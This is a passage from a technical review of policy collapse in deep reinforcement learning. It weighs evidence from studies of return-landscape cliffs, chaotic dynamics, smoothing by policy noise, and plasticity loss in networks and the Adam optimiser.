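|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.000001 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.03% | +0.03% |
| 128 | 0.0001 | −4% | +2.3% | −0.01% | −0.03% |
| 128 | 0.01 | −0.3% | +2.0% | 0.0% | +0.4% |
| 128 | 0.5 | −8.5% | +1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2,048 | 0.000001 | −0.5% | +0.2% | −0.1% | −0.4% |
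| 2,048 | 0.0001 | −7.0% | +4.4% | −0.2% | −0.1% |
| 2,048 | 0.01 | −3.9% | +2.9% | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| 2,048 | 0.5 | −3.6% | −0.3% | 0.0% | +0.3% |

A2C lost return on the cliff checkpoints at every setting and gained return on the other checkpoints at all but one setting. PPO's return changed by at most 0.4% on either set of checkpoints.

The A2C result is informative because A2C's updates could easily have missed the cliffs, yet the cliff checkpoints still did worse. The updates used far less data than the gradient that located the cliffs. If an update's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, the update would need a length of 0.4 to move 0.04 towards the cliff.

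But a cliff is a drop of at least half the return, and A2C's worst average loss was only 8.5%. The average of −7.0% would result if about one trial in five lost half its return and the rest gained 4.4%, the average for non-cliff trials. It would also result if one checkpoint lost 84% and the other eleven didn't change. Sullivan and colleagues report only averages, which don't support their statement that A2C "often" dives off cliffs.

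The losses also do not grow steadily with the learning rate, although they should if overshooting causes them. With rollouts of 2,048 steps, A2C's loss on cliff checkpoints rose from 0.5% to 7.0% between the two lowest learning rates, then fell to 3.9% and 3.6% at the two highest. A very large step might pass over the low-return region and land somewhere better, but the experiment did not test this.

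Part of the gap between the two sets may come from a difference in returns rather than from cliffs. Because of the 25% condition, the cliff checkpoints probably had higher returns than the others, so they had more to lose and less to gain from almost any update. The researchers chose the non-cliff checkpoints arbitrarily from those that failed the criterion and did not match the two sets on return. Matching them would have shown how much of the gap remains when returns are similar.

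The checkpoints also came from PPO runs, so A2C started from policies it had not trained, and the test can't show how often A2C encounters cliffs in its own training. PPO's best checkpoint usually came near the end of a run, so the cliffs beside earlier checkpoints did not generally stop it from improving.

Using this procedure as an early warning would take a very large number of steps. Sullivan and colleagues identified each cliff by measuring the return further along the gradient, which takes 6 million steps for 30 points, plus another million to estimate the gradient. That is seven times the length of an entire TD3 or SAC run in the experiments of Rahn and colleagues. Making the next update and measuring the return afterward would take far fewer steps.

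### What protects PPO

Sullivan and colleagues present the comparison as empirical evidence that one reason for PPO's success is that it avoids cliffs that A2C falls off. However, PPO barely improved at the non-cliff checkpoints, where A2C gained up to 4.4%. PPO could be avoiding cliffs because its updates hardly change the policy, or because they make good progress but stop before the cliff, and the table doesn't show which.

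The results at a learning rate of 0.5 are especially hard to attribute to the clip. At PPO's first gradient step on a batch, the new policy is identical to the old one, so the probability ratio is 1 for every action and the clip has no effect. A first step at such a high learning rate should change almost any policy drastically, yet the average return on cliff checkpoints changed by 0.0% at both rollout lengths, so something other than the clip probably kept these updates small.

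The researchers call the comparison preliminary and do not claim to know which component protects PPO. They point to earlier work that traced much of PPO's advantage to implementation details and better settings. They also acknowledge that they deliberately used suboptimal settings, and that well-tuned settings should not allow such sharp drops. They suspect that small cliffs slowly degrade training, but leave the question of how often cliffs affect it in practice to future work.

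Their other main concern is scale. Any continuous fall looks gentle from close up and sudden from far enough away, and the researchers scaled the random and gradient directions differently, which might make cliffs appear where there are none. They reply that in InvertedDoublePendulum the return fell much faster forwards than backwards, although both directions had the same scale. This is a good answer for that task, but for the others they rely on A2C's losses, which they take as confirmation that most of the cliffs are real. They accept that their plots may have missed some cliffs and mislabelled other checkpoints.

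### When the ground below the cliff is flat

Whether training recovers from a sudden drop in return depends partly on the resulting policy. Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024) found in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes* that when steps are longer than the best size, the policy overcommits to poor actions and training takes longer. An overcommitted policy rarely tries other actions, so training produces little evidence that they would be better.

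Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, studied an extreme case, in which a policy bids for advertising space. In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If the rival bids h and the space is worth v, a bid of a earns

r(a) = 0 if a < h, and v − a if a ≥ h

The best bid is just above h, at the edge of a cliff. Every bid below h earns zero, so the returns there don't show whether to raise or lower the bid.

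In the experiments, each episode has five auctions and the rival always bids 5. The policy pays for each win immediately and receives the value of its wins at the end of the episode. The highest possible return is 25, from winning all five auctions at a price of about 5 when each win is worth 10.

The policy draws its bids from a normal distribution that starts with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At first it wins every auction but makes no profit, so training lowers its bids towards the cliff. The following figures assume that a win is worth 10 and the standard deviation stays at 0.5. Each update uses 50 episodes, or 250 auctions.

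| Mean bid | Auctions won | Average profit per auction | Expected wins per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.00 | 250 |
| 6 | 98% | 3.88 | 244 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.30 | 125 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.11 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.003% | 0.0002 | 0.008 |

Because the bids vary, the expected return falls over a narrow range of mean bids instead of at a single point. At a mean of 4, the policy still wins about six auctions per update and could learn from them, but at a mean of 3 it would win only about one every 126 updates.

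This keeps REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, from recovering, because it weights each action by the return that follows it. An episode without a win has a return of zero and contributes nothing to the update, so if every episode in the batch is like that, the policy doesn't change. The update that pushes the policy over the cliff can use many profitable bids, but recovery depends on bids that the policy has almost stopped making. Kumar and colleagues call the result zero collapse.

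### Which runs collapsed

Kumar and colleagues trained REINFORCE and an actor-critic method for 500 updates at fixed learning rates, with three seeds per learning rate. They counted a run as collapsed if its average return reached at least 5 at some point but averaged less than 1 over the last 100 updates. They called the collapse "delayed" if the return was still 5 or higher at some point after the first fifth of training, and "early" otherwise.

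| Method | Learning rate | Outcome of the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁷ | All collapsed early |
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁶ | Two collapsed early, one stayed at a low return |
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁵ | None ever reached a return of 1 |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁹ | None collapsed, but learning was slow |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁸ | All collapsed after substantial learning |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁷ | All collapsed early |

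The REINFORCE outcomes were the same whether or not the method subtracted a learned prediction from the return. Even the very small learning rates can produce large steps, because the method sums the loss over all 250 auctions and doesn't scale the rewards.

The three actor-critic runs at 10⁻⁸ are clear cases of policy collapse. Each policy learned to earn a substantial return, which then dropped to nearly zero and stayed there until training ended. The runs at 10⁻⁹ don't prove that a lower rate is safe, since they may not have come close enough to the edge of a cliff within 500 updates.

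To test whether long steps caused the collapses, Kumar and colleagues capped the length of every update. All 18 REINFORCE runs then kept a high return over 1,000 updates. This is better evidence for overshooting than the A2C comparison, because the researchers changed the step while keeping the task, network and starting policy the same. The cap was less reliable for the actor-critic, which still collapsed in two of three runs at the loosest limit.

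The failure to recover might also have come from the network. These policies had ReLU outputs, which stop learning once their input turns negative. When Kumar and colleagues replaced them with a smooth function, several settings that had collapsed kept a high return. But in 1,000-update runs with the smooth outputs, the actor-critic still collapsed with all three seeds at 10⁻⁶ and again at 10⁻⁵. ReLU outputs may make collapse more likely, but it can happen without them.

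Kumar and colleagues found another possible cause of the actor-critic's failures by rerunning one of the 10⁻⁸ runs and stopping it shortly before the point where the original run's return had vanished. They examined a state with two auctions left, in which the policy had already won one space, worth 10 at the end of the episode. Losing the current auction would leave the policy with about 10, while winning it at a price of 5 would bring the total to about 15. However, the critic predicted almost nothing from the remaining steps in either case. It therefore valued losing at 0 and winning at −5, so it favoured losing by about 5 when winning was better by about 5.

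An actor that follows this critic will lower its bids however short its steps are, so overshooting can't be the whole explanation for this collapse. But the critic's error may also have been a result of the collapse. After losing the current auction, the policy had an expected return of only about 0.013 from the final one, so it was already winning that auction roughly 0.3% of the time. A critic trained almost entirely on zero returns will learn to predict zero. The diagnosis also covers only one state in one run, so it can't show whether the error or the collapse came first.

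Kumar and colleagues designed their task around a threshold and did not test PPO. In many other tasks, the ground below a cliff still slopes. A Walker2d robot that falls after 310 steps earns slightly more than one that falls after 300, so the difference in return can still guide updates toward better policies. Sullivan and colleagues found the most extreme cliffs in easy tasks and the flattest ground in Atari games with rare rewards. The auction combines a steep cliff with flat ground below it, which seems to be less common in the standard benchmarks.

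## The case that roughness comes from chaotic dynamics

Line searches and post-update returns show that small changes in θ can ruin a policy, possibly because a robot's position at each step depends on its position at the step before. A tiny difference in one action can therefore grow until the robot trips, as in the missteps that Rahn and colleagues found. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, argue that this growth can make the return landscape so rough that it has no gradient. They regard the roughness as a property of the task, which would mean that better gradient estimates could not remove it.

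### When differences outgrow the discount

Suppose a deterministic policy controls a deterministic simulator, and two episodes start a tiny distance δ apart. In a chaotic system, the distance grows to roughly δe^(λt) after t steps, until the limited range of possible states stops it. The growth rate λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent:

λ = lim sup(t→∞) lim sup(‖ΔZ₀‖→0) (1/t) log(‖ΔZ(t)‖ / ‖ΔZ₀‖)

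Here ΔZ₀ is the initial difference between the two states and ΔZ(t) is the difference after t steps. The exponent is called "maximal" because it is measured along the initial direction in which the difference grows fastest. If λ is 0.1, the difference grows by about 10.5% per step. If λ is negative, the two episodes converge.

Discounting works against this growth, because it multiplies a difference in reward at step t by γᵗ. If rewards differ in proportion to states, step t changes the return by about

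δe^(λt) × γᵗ = δe^((λ + log γ)t)

This quantity shrinks with time when λ is below −log γ, so the later steps hardly matter. When λ is above that threshold, the trajectories separate faster than discounting shrinks the difference, and later steps matter more than earlier ones. For this to happen, the separation must grow by more than about 1% per step at γ = 0.99, or more than about 11% per step at γ = 0.9.

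### How rough the return can become

A function g has Hölder exponent α at a point x if, for every nearby y and some constant C,

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ C‖x − y‖^α

With α = 1 (Lipschitz continuity), cutting a step to a thousandth of its length also cuts the limit on the change in g to a thousandth. With α = 0.1, the same cut only halves the limit. If the limit does not hold for α = 1 at a point, the function has no derivative there.

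Wang and colleagues prove that when λ exceeds −log γ, the discounted return is Hölder continuous in both the start state and θ, with exponent −log γ/λ. The proof assumes that the dynamics, costs and policy have no jumps, that the states stay bounded, and that trajectories separate no faster than a constant times δe^(λt).

The proof looks for the largest power p such that a change of δ in the start state changes the return by at most a constant times δᵖ. It splits the sum over time into three parts:

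1. In the early terms, the trajectories are still close, so the growth formula limits their difference. The total is small enough up to about step (1 − p) log(1/δ) / (λ + log γ).
2. In the late terms, the trajectories may be completely different, but costs are bounded and discounting has made them small. The total is small enough from about step p log(1/δ) / (−log γ) onward.
3. In the middle terms, neither argument works. The proof therefore succeeds only if the number of middle terms doesn't keep growing as δ shrinks, which requires p ≤ −log γ/λ.

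With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.0953 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the early argument works up to step 145 and the late argument works from there on when p is 0.105, so together they cover every term. When p is 0.2, the early argument works only up to step 130 and the late one only from step 275, so neither covers the terms in between.

The proof then extends this result to θ. Changing θ alters the action at every step, and the effect on the return is a discounted sum of the altered actions' effects, each of which is subject to the same kind of limit.

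### A system with one number as its state

A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows how large the effect can be. The state s is a number between −1 and 1, and the penalty at each step is |s|, so the best state is 0. The policy multiplies the state by θ, and the result, clipped to the range from −1 to 1, becomes the next state.

With θ = 1.1, a state of exactly 0 stays at 0 and has zero cost. Any other state moves 10% further from 0 at each step until it reaches the edge, where the cost is 1 per step. The Lyapunov exponent at 0 is log 1.1, or 0.0953. With γ = 0.99, the Hölder exponent is therefore 0.01005/0.0953, or about 0.105, and the highest possible discounted cost is 100.

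| Start state | First step at the edge | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0 |
| 10⁻¹² | 290 | 6.0 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 194 | 15.9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 145 | 25.9 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 97 | 42.1 |
| 10⁻² | 49 | 68.3 |

Moving the start state from 0 to one millionth raises the cost to about 26. About 23 of that comes from time spent at the edge, and the paper's general formula also gives a minimum of about 23. Starting a hundred times closer to 0 reduces the cost by only about 38%, so no larger exponent would fit. The example therefore shows that the theorem's guarantee for the value function (the return as a function of the start state) can't be improved in the worst case.

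However, this system is not chaotic. It has an unstable equilibrium, and Wang and colleagues note that such systems can also have positive Lyapunov exponents. The roughness exists only at 0. Two episodes that start close together around 0.5 both reach the edge within about eight steps and are identical from then on.

The example also doesn't show what the return landscape looks like, because an episode that starts at exactly 0 has zero cost for every θ. The paper's second example adds another parameter, θ₂, which gives each action a small random push. With θ = 1.1 and γ = 0.99 as before, raising θ₂ from 0 to one millionth increases the discounted cost by at least 23. The return can therefore be as sensitive to a parameter as to the start state.

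### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem sets an upper limit on how much the return can change, so the actual landscape may be much smoother than the theorem allows. For example, if the cost were the same in every state, the landscape would be flat however chaotic the dynamics were, as Wang and colleagues point out. The landscape is as rough as the theorem allows only if the costs continue to differ between trajectories after they separate.

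The theorem proves only that the objective can be fractal, meaning rough at every scale, when λ exceeds −log γ. Later papers sometimes overstate this result, and *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the objective as fractal whenever the condition holds. The direct evidence that it sometimes is fractal comes from plots, such as one for the logistic map, a textbook chaotic system with one parameter. For parameter values between 3.3 and 3.9, the plotted return becomes more jagged as γ increases, and it fluctuates violently even within a very small part of that range.

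The theorem also concerns episodes that never end. Wang and colleagues state that the objective is smooth if the episode has a finite length and the dynamics are differentiable. This covers most simulated tasks in principle, but the slope can be enormous. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, give a limit on it for an episode of T steps:

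slope ≤ K_R × ((γK_f)ᵀ − 1) / (γK_f − 1)

K_f is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states, and K_R is the steepness of the reward. In the one-dimensional example, γK_f is 1.089 and K_R is 1. The limit on the slope is about 790 for 50 steps, 57,000 for 100 steps and 10³⁸ for 1,000 steps, and the cost does rise this steeply just beside 0. But the slope of 10³⁸ applies only over a distance far smaller than any training update. For training, how much the return changes over the length of an update therefore matters more than whether a derivative exists.

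The earlier maps and post-update distributions also use undiscounted returns, so a divergence can affect the return until the episode ends. If an error takes 145 steps to become large, it can still affect the return at full weight for the remaining 855 steps of a 1,000-step episode.

Contacts and falls can break the assumptions behind both results. In some simulators, a foot hitting the ground can change the robot's velocity abruptly. Ending the episode when the robot falls also creates a jump in the return, because a robot that stays just above the height limit keeps earning reward, while one that drops just below it earns nothing more. The return can therefore have cliffs even if nearby trajectories never separate exponentially. The size of the jump depends heavily on discounting. With equal rewards at every step, a fall at step 300 of 1,000 removes 70% of the undiscounted return but only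 about 5% of the discounted return at γ = 0.99.

### A test for local smoothness

Wang and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the roughness around a given policy θ₀ without knowing λ:

1. Draw many policies from a normal distribution centred on θ₀, with standard deviation σ in every direction.
2. Compute the return of each policy and the variance of those returns.
3. Repeat with different values of σ.
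4. Plot the logarithm of the variance against the logarithm of σ, and fit a straight line.

If the return is Lipschitz continuous around θ₀, the variance is at most a constant times σ², so the line should have a slope of at least 2 for small σ. If the return changes in proportion to the α-th power of the distance from θ₀, the slope is 2α. The researchers treat a slope below 2 as a sign that the return is not differentiable at θ₀.

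They tried the test on three systems, each with a randomly drawn policy and γ = 0.9. For an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, the slope was 1.98. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated a Hölder exponent of 0.43, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.86. At that slope, halving σ would reduce the variance by only 45%, compared with 75% for a smooth return. The hopper's slope was also far below 2.

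They also plotted the return along an estimated gradient at several discount factors. The hopper's curve was almost straight at γ = 0.8, somewhat rough at 0.9 and completely jagged at 0.99. The acrobot's curve also became rougher as γ increased. The theory predicts this, but a higher γ gives more weight to everything late in an episode, including a fall with some other cause. The plots therefore show that late differences matter but don't prove that chaos produces them.

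A low slope also doesn't prove that the derivative doesn't exist. The researchers approximated each return by its first 1,000 terms, and a finite sum is smooth when the dynamics are differentiable, so the acrobot's slope should rise to 2 at small enough σ. The test measures roughness only over the sampled range of σ, which is still useful for studying training if that range includes the length of a typical update.

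In these experiments, the researchers drew the policies at random instead of taking checkpoints from training, and they did not compare failed runs with successful ones. They say the rough landscape partly explains why policy gradient methods struggle with the acrobot, but they did not train any policies to check. The hopper policy's weights had a standard deviation of 10. Weights this large probably make the network switch abruptly between extreme outputs, which could make the landscape rougher than it is around a trained policy.

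### Chaos in trained policies

*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* provides better evidence about trained policies by estimating Lyapunov exponents for SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment. The researchers trained three policies per algorithm on each of seven tasks. They followed tiny changes in the state for 1,000 steps from each of 20 start states per policy.

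On one cheetah and three walker tasks, all three algorithms produced policies that earned high rewards but had positive exponents. On simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the exponents were negative for SAC and TD3 and slightly positive for Dreamer V3. In one walking example, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees made the robot's movements diverge after about 50 steps. If the difference had reached 6 degrees by then, it would have grown by about 20% per step, far above the 1% needed at γ = 0.99. The long-run growth rate may differ from the rate over these first 50 steps.

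The same measurements weaken the idea that roughness is built into the task. When the researchers applied no actions, the exponent was zero in every environment, so the chaos came from the policy and the body together. Policies for the same robot could therefore have very different exponents, and training could raise or lower them.

A positive exponent also doesn't necessarily harm the return. Two robots that walk equally well but out of step are in very different states at any moment, yet they earn the same reward. The researchers therefore measured separately how fast the rewards diverged, and found positive exponents on the same four tasks. For one SAC policy on the walking task, varying the size of a small initial disturbance produced large differences in total reward. These disturbances changed only the state, so they show how easily a small error can grow, but not how often a parameter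 update causes one.

Estimating the exponent takes much less simulation than measuring a post-update return distribution. Following a pair of nearby episodes from each of 20 start states for 1,000 steps takes about 40,000 simulation steps, while evaluating 1,000 alternative updates takes up to a million. Estimating the full set of exponents takes more steps than estimating one, because it needs a separate disturbance for each dimension of the state.

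### Averaging over noise

Researchers had noticed chaos in policy search several years earlier. In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) trained policies inside a learned model of a cart that has to swing up a pole. The model includes random noise, and they estimated the expected return from 1,000 simulated episodes. They then moved the policy's parameters along a random line and compared two ways to estimate the gradient.

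One method differentiates each simulated episode from start to finish. It worked well at one end of the line, but at the other end the variance of its estimate was about 400,000 times as large, and an accurate estimate would have taken around 400 million episodes. This "curse of chaos" appeared in episodes of only 30 steps (three seconds at ten actions per second).

The other method is a likelihood ratio gradient, which belongs to the same family as the policy gradient. It uses episode returns but not their derivatives, and it stayed accurate along the whole line. Its estimates also agreed with slopes the researchers calculated from larger changes in the parameters. They concluded that the true expected return is smooth, although individual episode returns are extremely erratic.

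Jagged maps of R(θ), the single-rollout return, can therefore coexist with a smooth J(θ). But the smoothing requires enough randomness. When the noise was very low, Parmas and colleagues raised the success rate of their combined method from 82% to 96% by multiplying the model's noise variance by 100.

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, explain how a policy's own random actions can smooth the landscape. They consider a Gaussian policy, which draws each action from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In a given state s, the average value of its action is

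L(μ, σ²) = ∫ Q(s, a) N(a; μ, σ²) da

Q(s, a) is the return expected after taking action a in state s, and N is the normal density. The integral averages Q over nearby actions, so L changes smoothly with μ even if Q is jagged. Mathematicians call this averaging mollification. L follows the heat equation, with σ² in the role of time.

Averaging flattens narrow features of Q more than broad ones. It multiplies the height of ripples of wavelength w by exp(−2π²σ²/w²). About 95% of the height remains when σ is a twentieth of the wavelength, but less than 1% remains when σ is half the wavelength.

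This result applies to one state at a time. A network's parameters affect its actions in many states at once, so a change that improves its action in one state may worsen its action in another. The researchers therefore say that smoothing makes a useful direction available but does not guarantee that training will find a good policy.

### What the smoothing costs

More noise makes the objective smoother but moves it further from the original. To test this trade-off, Wang and colleagues used four noise levels (σ), with five random seeds for each, to train a hopper to stand. Training succeeded with σ at 0.05 and 0.5 but failed at 0.005 and 5. They attribute the failure at 0.005 to a landscape that was still rough, and the failure at 5 to smoothing that had removed the good solution.

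The landscape around the hopper's initial policy was jagged, but after 100 rounds of training with σ = 0.05, the policy had reached a smooth region and the hopper could stand. So roughness around an early checkpoint doesn't mean a run will fail, at least when the noise is suitable. However, the researchers chose σ in advance, and the smoothing weakens if training reduces σ. They prove that a policy that still acts randomly can't be at a strict local peak of L. Training that converges to such a peak must therefore remove the noise, which brings back the original roughness.

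Wang and colleagues' clearest failure involved a two-propeller drone that had to hover without tipping over. They started training from a policy that a standard control method had identified as optimal, with σ = 0.1. The return fell after the first round of training and did not recover in the 50 rounds they ran, so this run meets the definition of policy collapse, even though the drone's dynamics are not chaotic. They found that the optimal policy sat on a narrow spike in the landscape, and they argue that the policy's noise smoothed the spike away, so the gradient could not guide training back to it.

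The simulation's time step of 0.1 seconds may have helped create the spike. The policy's settings suit a drone that corrects its tilt continuously. If the policy made only one correction per step, a rough calculation for the tilt alone suggests that small errors would grow instead of dying out. The policy would then balance only from a perfect start, and almost any change would make it fail.

### Later work on critics and chaotic tasks

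If the return changes rapidly with θ, the critic's value estimates may also lag behind the policy. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) used the 2023 theorem to argue that one policy update can change the true values too much for a few critic updates to correct. They then increased the number of critic updates per round in a basic policy gradient method with essentially the same objective as A2C. With this change alone, the method matched or beat PPO on the standard continuous control benchmarks they tested.

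The result offers another explanation for PPO's advantage over A2C. On the Hopper task, standard PPO repeatedly exceeded its limit on the probability ratio, while a version that made a single pass over each batch stayed within the limit and did worse. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra passes help mainly because they train the critic more, and that clipping keeps those passes from changing the policy too much. The experiments are stronger evidence that the critic matters than that chaos plays a role. A critic could fail to keep up with the true values for many reasons, and the theorem gives only an upper bound on how quickly those values change, so it can't show that they change that quickly in practice.

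To test whether chaos prevents learning, Rudd-Jones and colleagues trained agents on four small chaotic systems, with six seeds per algorithm. They compared PPO with DQN, which predicts the average return of each action, and QRDQN, which predicts the whole distribution of returns for each action. PPO needed about a fifth of the training time of the others and reached the highest return on every system except the logistic map.

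The researchers credit PPO's success to the smoothing effect of random actions, but they did not vary the amount of randomness, so PPO's other differences from DQN could also explain its success. On the logistic map and one other system, the agents learned to hold the state near an unstable fixed point, which made the dynamics less chaotic as training went on. In the other two systems, the agent steered a swimmer through a flow that the agent could not make less chaotic, and PPO still learned to reach the goal.

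## The case that lasting collapse comes from changes in the learner

PPO can learn in chaotic systems, so a rough landscape does not by itself ruin a training run. When an agent learns well for millions of steps and then fails for good, something else may have changed. Several research groups look for the cause in the learner, meaning the neural network and the optimiser that turns gradients into weight changes.

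The return landscape leaves out part of the learner's state. The return at each point depends only on the parameters θ, but the next update also depends on averages the optimiser has accumulated over earlier updates. Two runs with identical parameters therefore have identical return landscapes, yet one may take a step several times as long as the other. A network can also lose plasticity, meaning that it reaches a state in which it learns poorly from any data.

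### An ant that stops walking

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) give a clear example of lasting collapse in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained an ant-like robot to walk, using PPO for 50 million steps. The average return over 30 runs rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode, and it never relearned to walk well, although the task stayed the same throughout.

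By then, the networks' weights had kept growing, and most of their units had become dormant, meaning they almost never switched on. The remaining units had become more alike. In a harder version of the task, where the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then kept getting worse.

The most effective remedy was continual backpropagation, which resets the units that contribute least. It keeps a running score u for each unit:

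u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. From time to time, the method picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. Combined with L2 regularisation, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero, this kept the return rising throughout the 50 million steps. L2 regularisation alone reduced the damage, but it kept the weights so small that the policy could not consistently produce good behaviour.

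The resets are good evidence that the network's state matters, because each one barely changes the robot's immediate behaviour. But over millions of steps, they also change which policies training visits. Dohare and colleagues did not measure the returns of neighbouring policies, so the runs with resets may also have passed through safer parts of the return landscape.

### Adam's two memories

Dohare, Lan and Mahmood had earlier traced policy collapse to the optimiser in *Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Most deep reinforcement learning uses Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight:

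m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Here g is the latest gradient for that weight. Adam then changes the weight by η × m/√v, where η is the learning rate. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. With the usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m mostly reflects the last 10 or so gradients and v the last 1,000. If the gradient is steady, m/√v is 1, so the step equals the learning rate.

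Gradients can suddenly grow when the policy begins to visit new states. The average m adjusts long before v does, so the steps are too long until v catches up. The table shows the step length, as a multiple of the learning rate, for a weight whose gradient has long been 1 and then jumps to 100 and stays there.

| Updates since the jump | β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 | β₁ = β₂ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
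| 5 | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The 2023 remedy was to make v discount old gradients as quickly as m does. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) explains that when the two rates match, v equals m² plus a variance that cannot be negative, so the step can't exceed the learning rate. But according to *Adapt or Forget* (2026), a large β₂, which makes v discount old gradients more slowly, works better over long, stable stretches, while a smaller one can be preferable when the learner must adapt quickly. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem by restarting Adam's step count when the training target changes.

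Oversized steps can't be the whole explanation. On the ant with changing friction, a specially tuned Adam did much better than the standard one, but its results still declined after the first two changes. The auction policies of Kumar and colleagues collapsed to zero even under plain gradient descent, which keeps no running averages. *A Study of Plasticity Loss* (2024) calls the early evidence for plasticity loss in algorithms like PPO preliminary, so it tests more environments.

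### When the network stops telling states apart

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, trace the collapse to the policy network's features, the outputs of its last hidden layer. They record the features for a batch of states in a table with one row per state and one column per unit, and compute its singular values s₁, s₂, …, s_D, from largest to smallest. The feature rank is the smallest k for which

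(s₁² + … + s_k²) / (s₁² + … + s_D²) > 0.99

A layer with hundreds of units but a feature rank of 3 describes almost everything it registers about a state with three numbers. Moalla and colleagues propose that collapse then unfolds as follows:

1. The data keep changing as the policy changes, and the inputs to the last hidden layer's units (the pre-activations) grow larger and larger.
2. Units die, meaning that they give the same output for every state, and the feature rank falls.
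3. The features of different states become more alike, so an update made for one state also changes the policy's actions in others.
4. PPO's clip stops working, because it can't block these side effects.
5. The policy ends up acting the same way in every state, and the network can no longer learn its way out.

The clip can fail when only one feature survives. Suppose that feature is 1 in state x and 3 in state y, and a good action has a probability of 0.50 in both. The usual clip should stop each probability at 0.60, which is 1.2 times its old value. The probability in y reaches 0.60 first, and y stops contributing to the update. But updates from x keep raising the weight that both states share until the probability in x is also 0.60. By then the probability in y is 0.77, or 1.54 times its old value, far above the limit of 1.2.

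To look for this process in real training, Moalla and colleagues ran PPO on six Atari games for 100 million frames and on four MuJoCo tasks for 5 million, with five seeds per setting. The policy's feature rank declined in five of the games and in seven of the eight combinations of MuJoCo task and unit type. The return collapsed in three games and three MuJoCo tasks. Making more passes over each batch made the collapse happen earlier, and in longer runs it happened regardless of the number of passes. In the game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the policy collapsed, so a failing critic did not cause that collapse.

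The strongest evidence for the learner account is the policy's failure to recover after the collapse. Most units in its last layer were dead, and it chose among the joystick moves almost uniformly, whatever was on the screen. A newly initialised network typically behaves in much the same way, yet it can learn the game. Since the two networks would earn similar returns and collect similar data, neither the task nor the policy's behaviour explains why only the new one improves.

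Moalla and colleagues tested learning ability directly, and their results fit this explanation. They took checkpoints from training and gave each a fixed amount of further training to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network. The remaining error, called capacity loss, rose sharply around the time the rank collapsed. Each test started with a fresh optimiser, so the error rose because the network itself had become harder to train.

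They also tried several remedies. Clearing Adam's averages after every batch, or making v forget as quickly as m, raised the feature rank on Atari but did not prevent collapse. Their own method, proximal feature optimization (PFO), was more successful. It adds a penalty for changing the pre-activations φ:

L = E[Σₜ ‖φ_new(sₜ) − φ_old(sₜ)‖²]

With PFO, collapse no longer occurred on Phoenix or NameThisGame in 15 runs per game. But PFO also restricts how far each round of updates can change the policy, which would help just as much if collapse came from a nearby cliff in the return landscape. The result therefore doesn't show that preserving the features prevented collapse.

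### What the 2026 work revises

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain why gradients might grow during training in the first place. They study PPO with a Gaussian policy, in which each action a has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gradient that makes an action more likely is

∇ log π(a | s) = ((a − μ) / σ²) × ∇μ

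A typical action lies about σ from the mean, so the gradient grows in proportion to 1/σ as the policy becomes less random. The sharpness of PPO's loss (its largest curvature) grows in proportion to 1/σ². If σ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, gradients become about 10 times as large and the sharpness about 100 times. These are lower bounds that hold under certain conditions, such as the mean action remaining sensitive to the weights.

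If σ shrinks smoothly, Adam largely cancels the growth of the gradients, but the loss still gets sharper. A learning rate that was safe early in training can therefore become too high, and Grieco and colleagues suggest lowering it in proportion to σ². Their analysis also explains why the 2023 remedy of matching Adam's two rates has a mixed record. It shortens the steps, which delays collapse, but it does not stop the loss from getting sharper.

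Their account can't explain the Atari collapses, because a policy that chooses among joystick moves has no σ. Those policies also ended up more random rather than less. Lasting collapse may well have different causes in different kinds of task.

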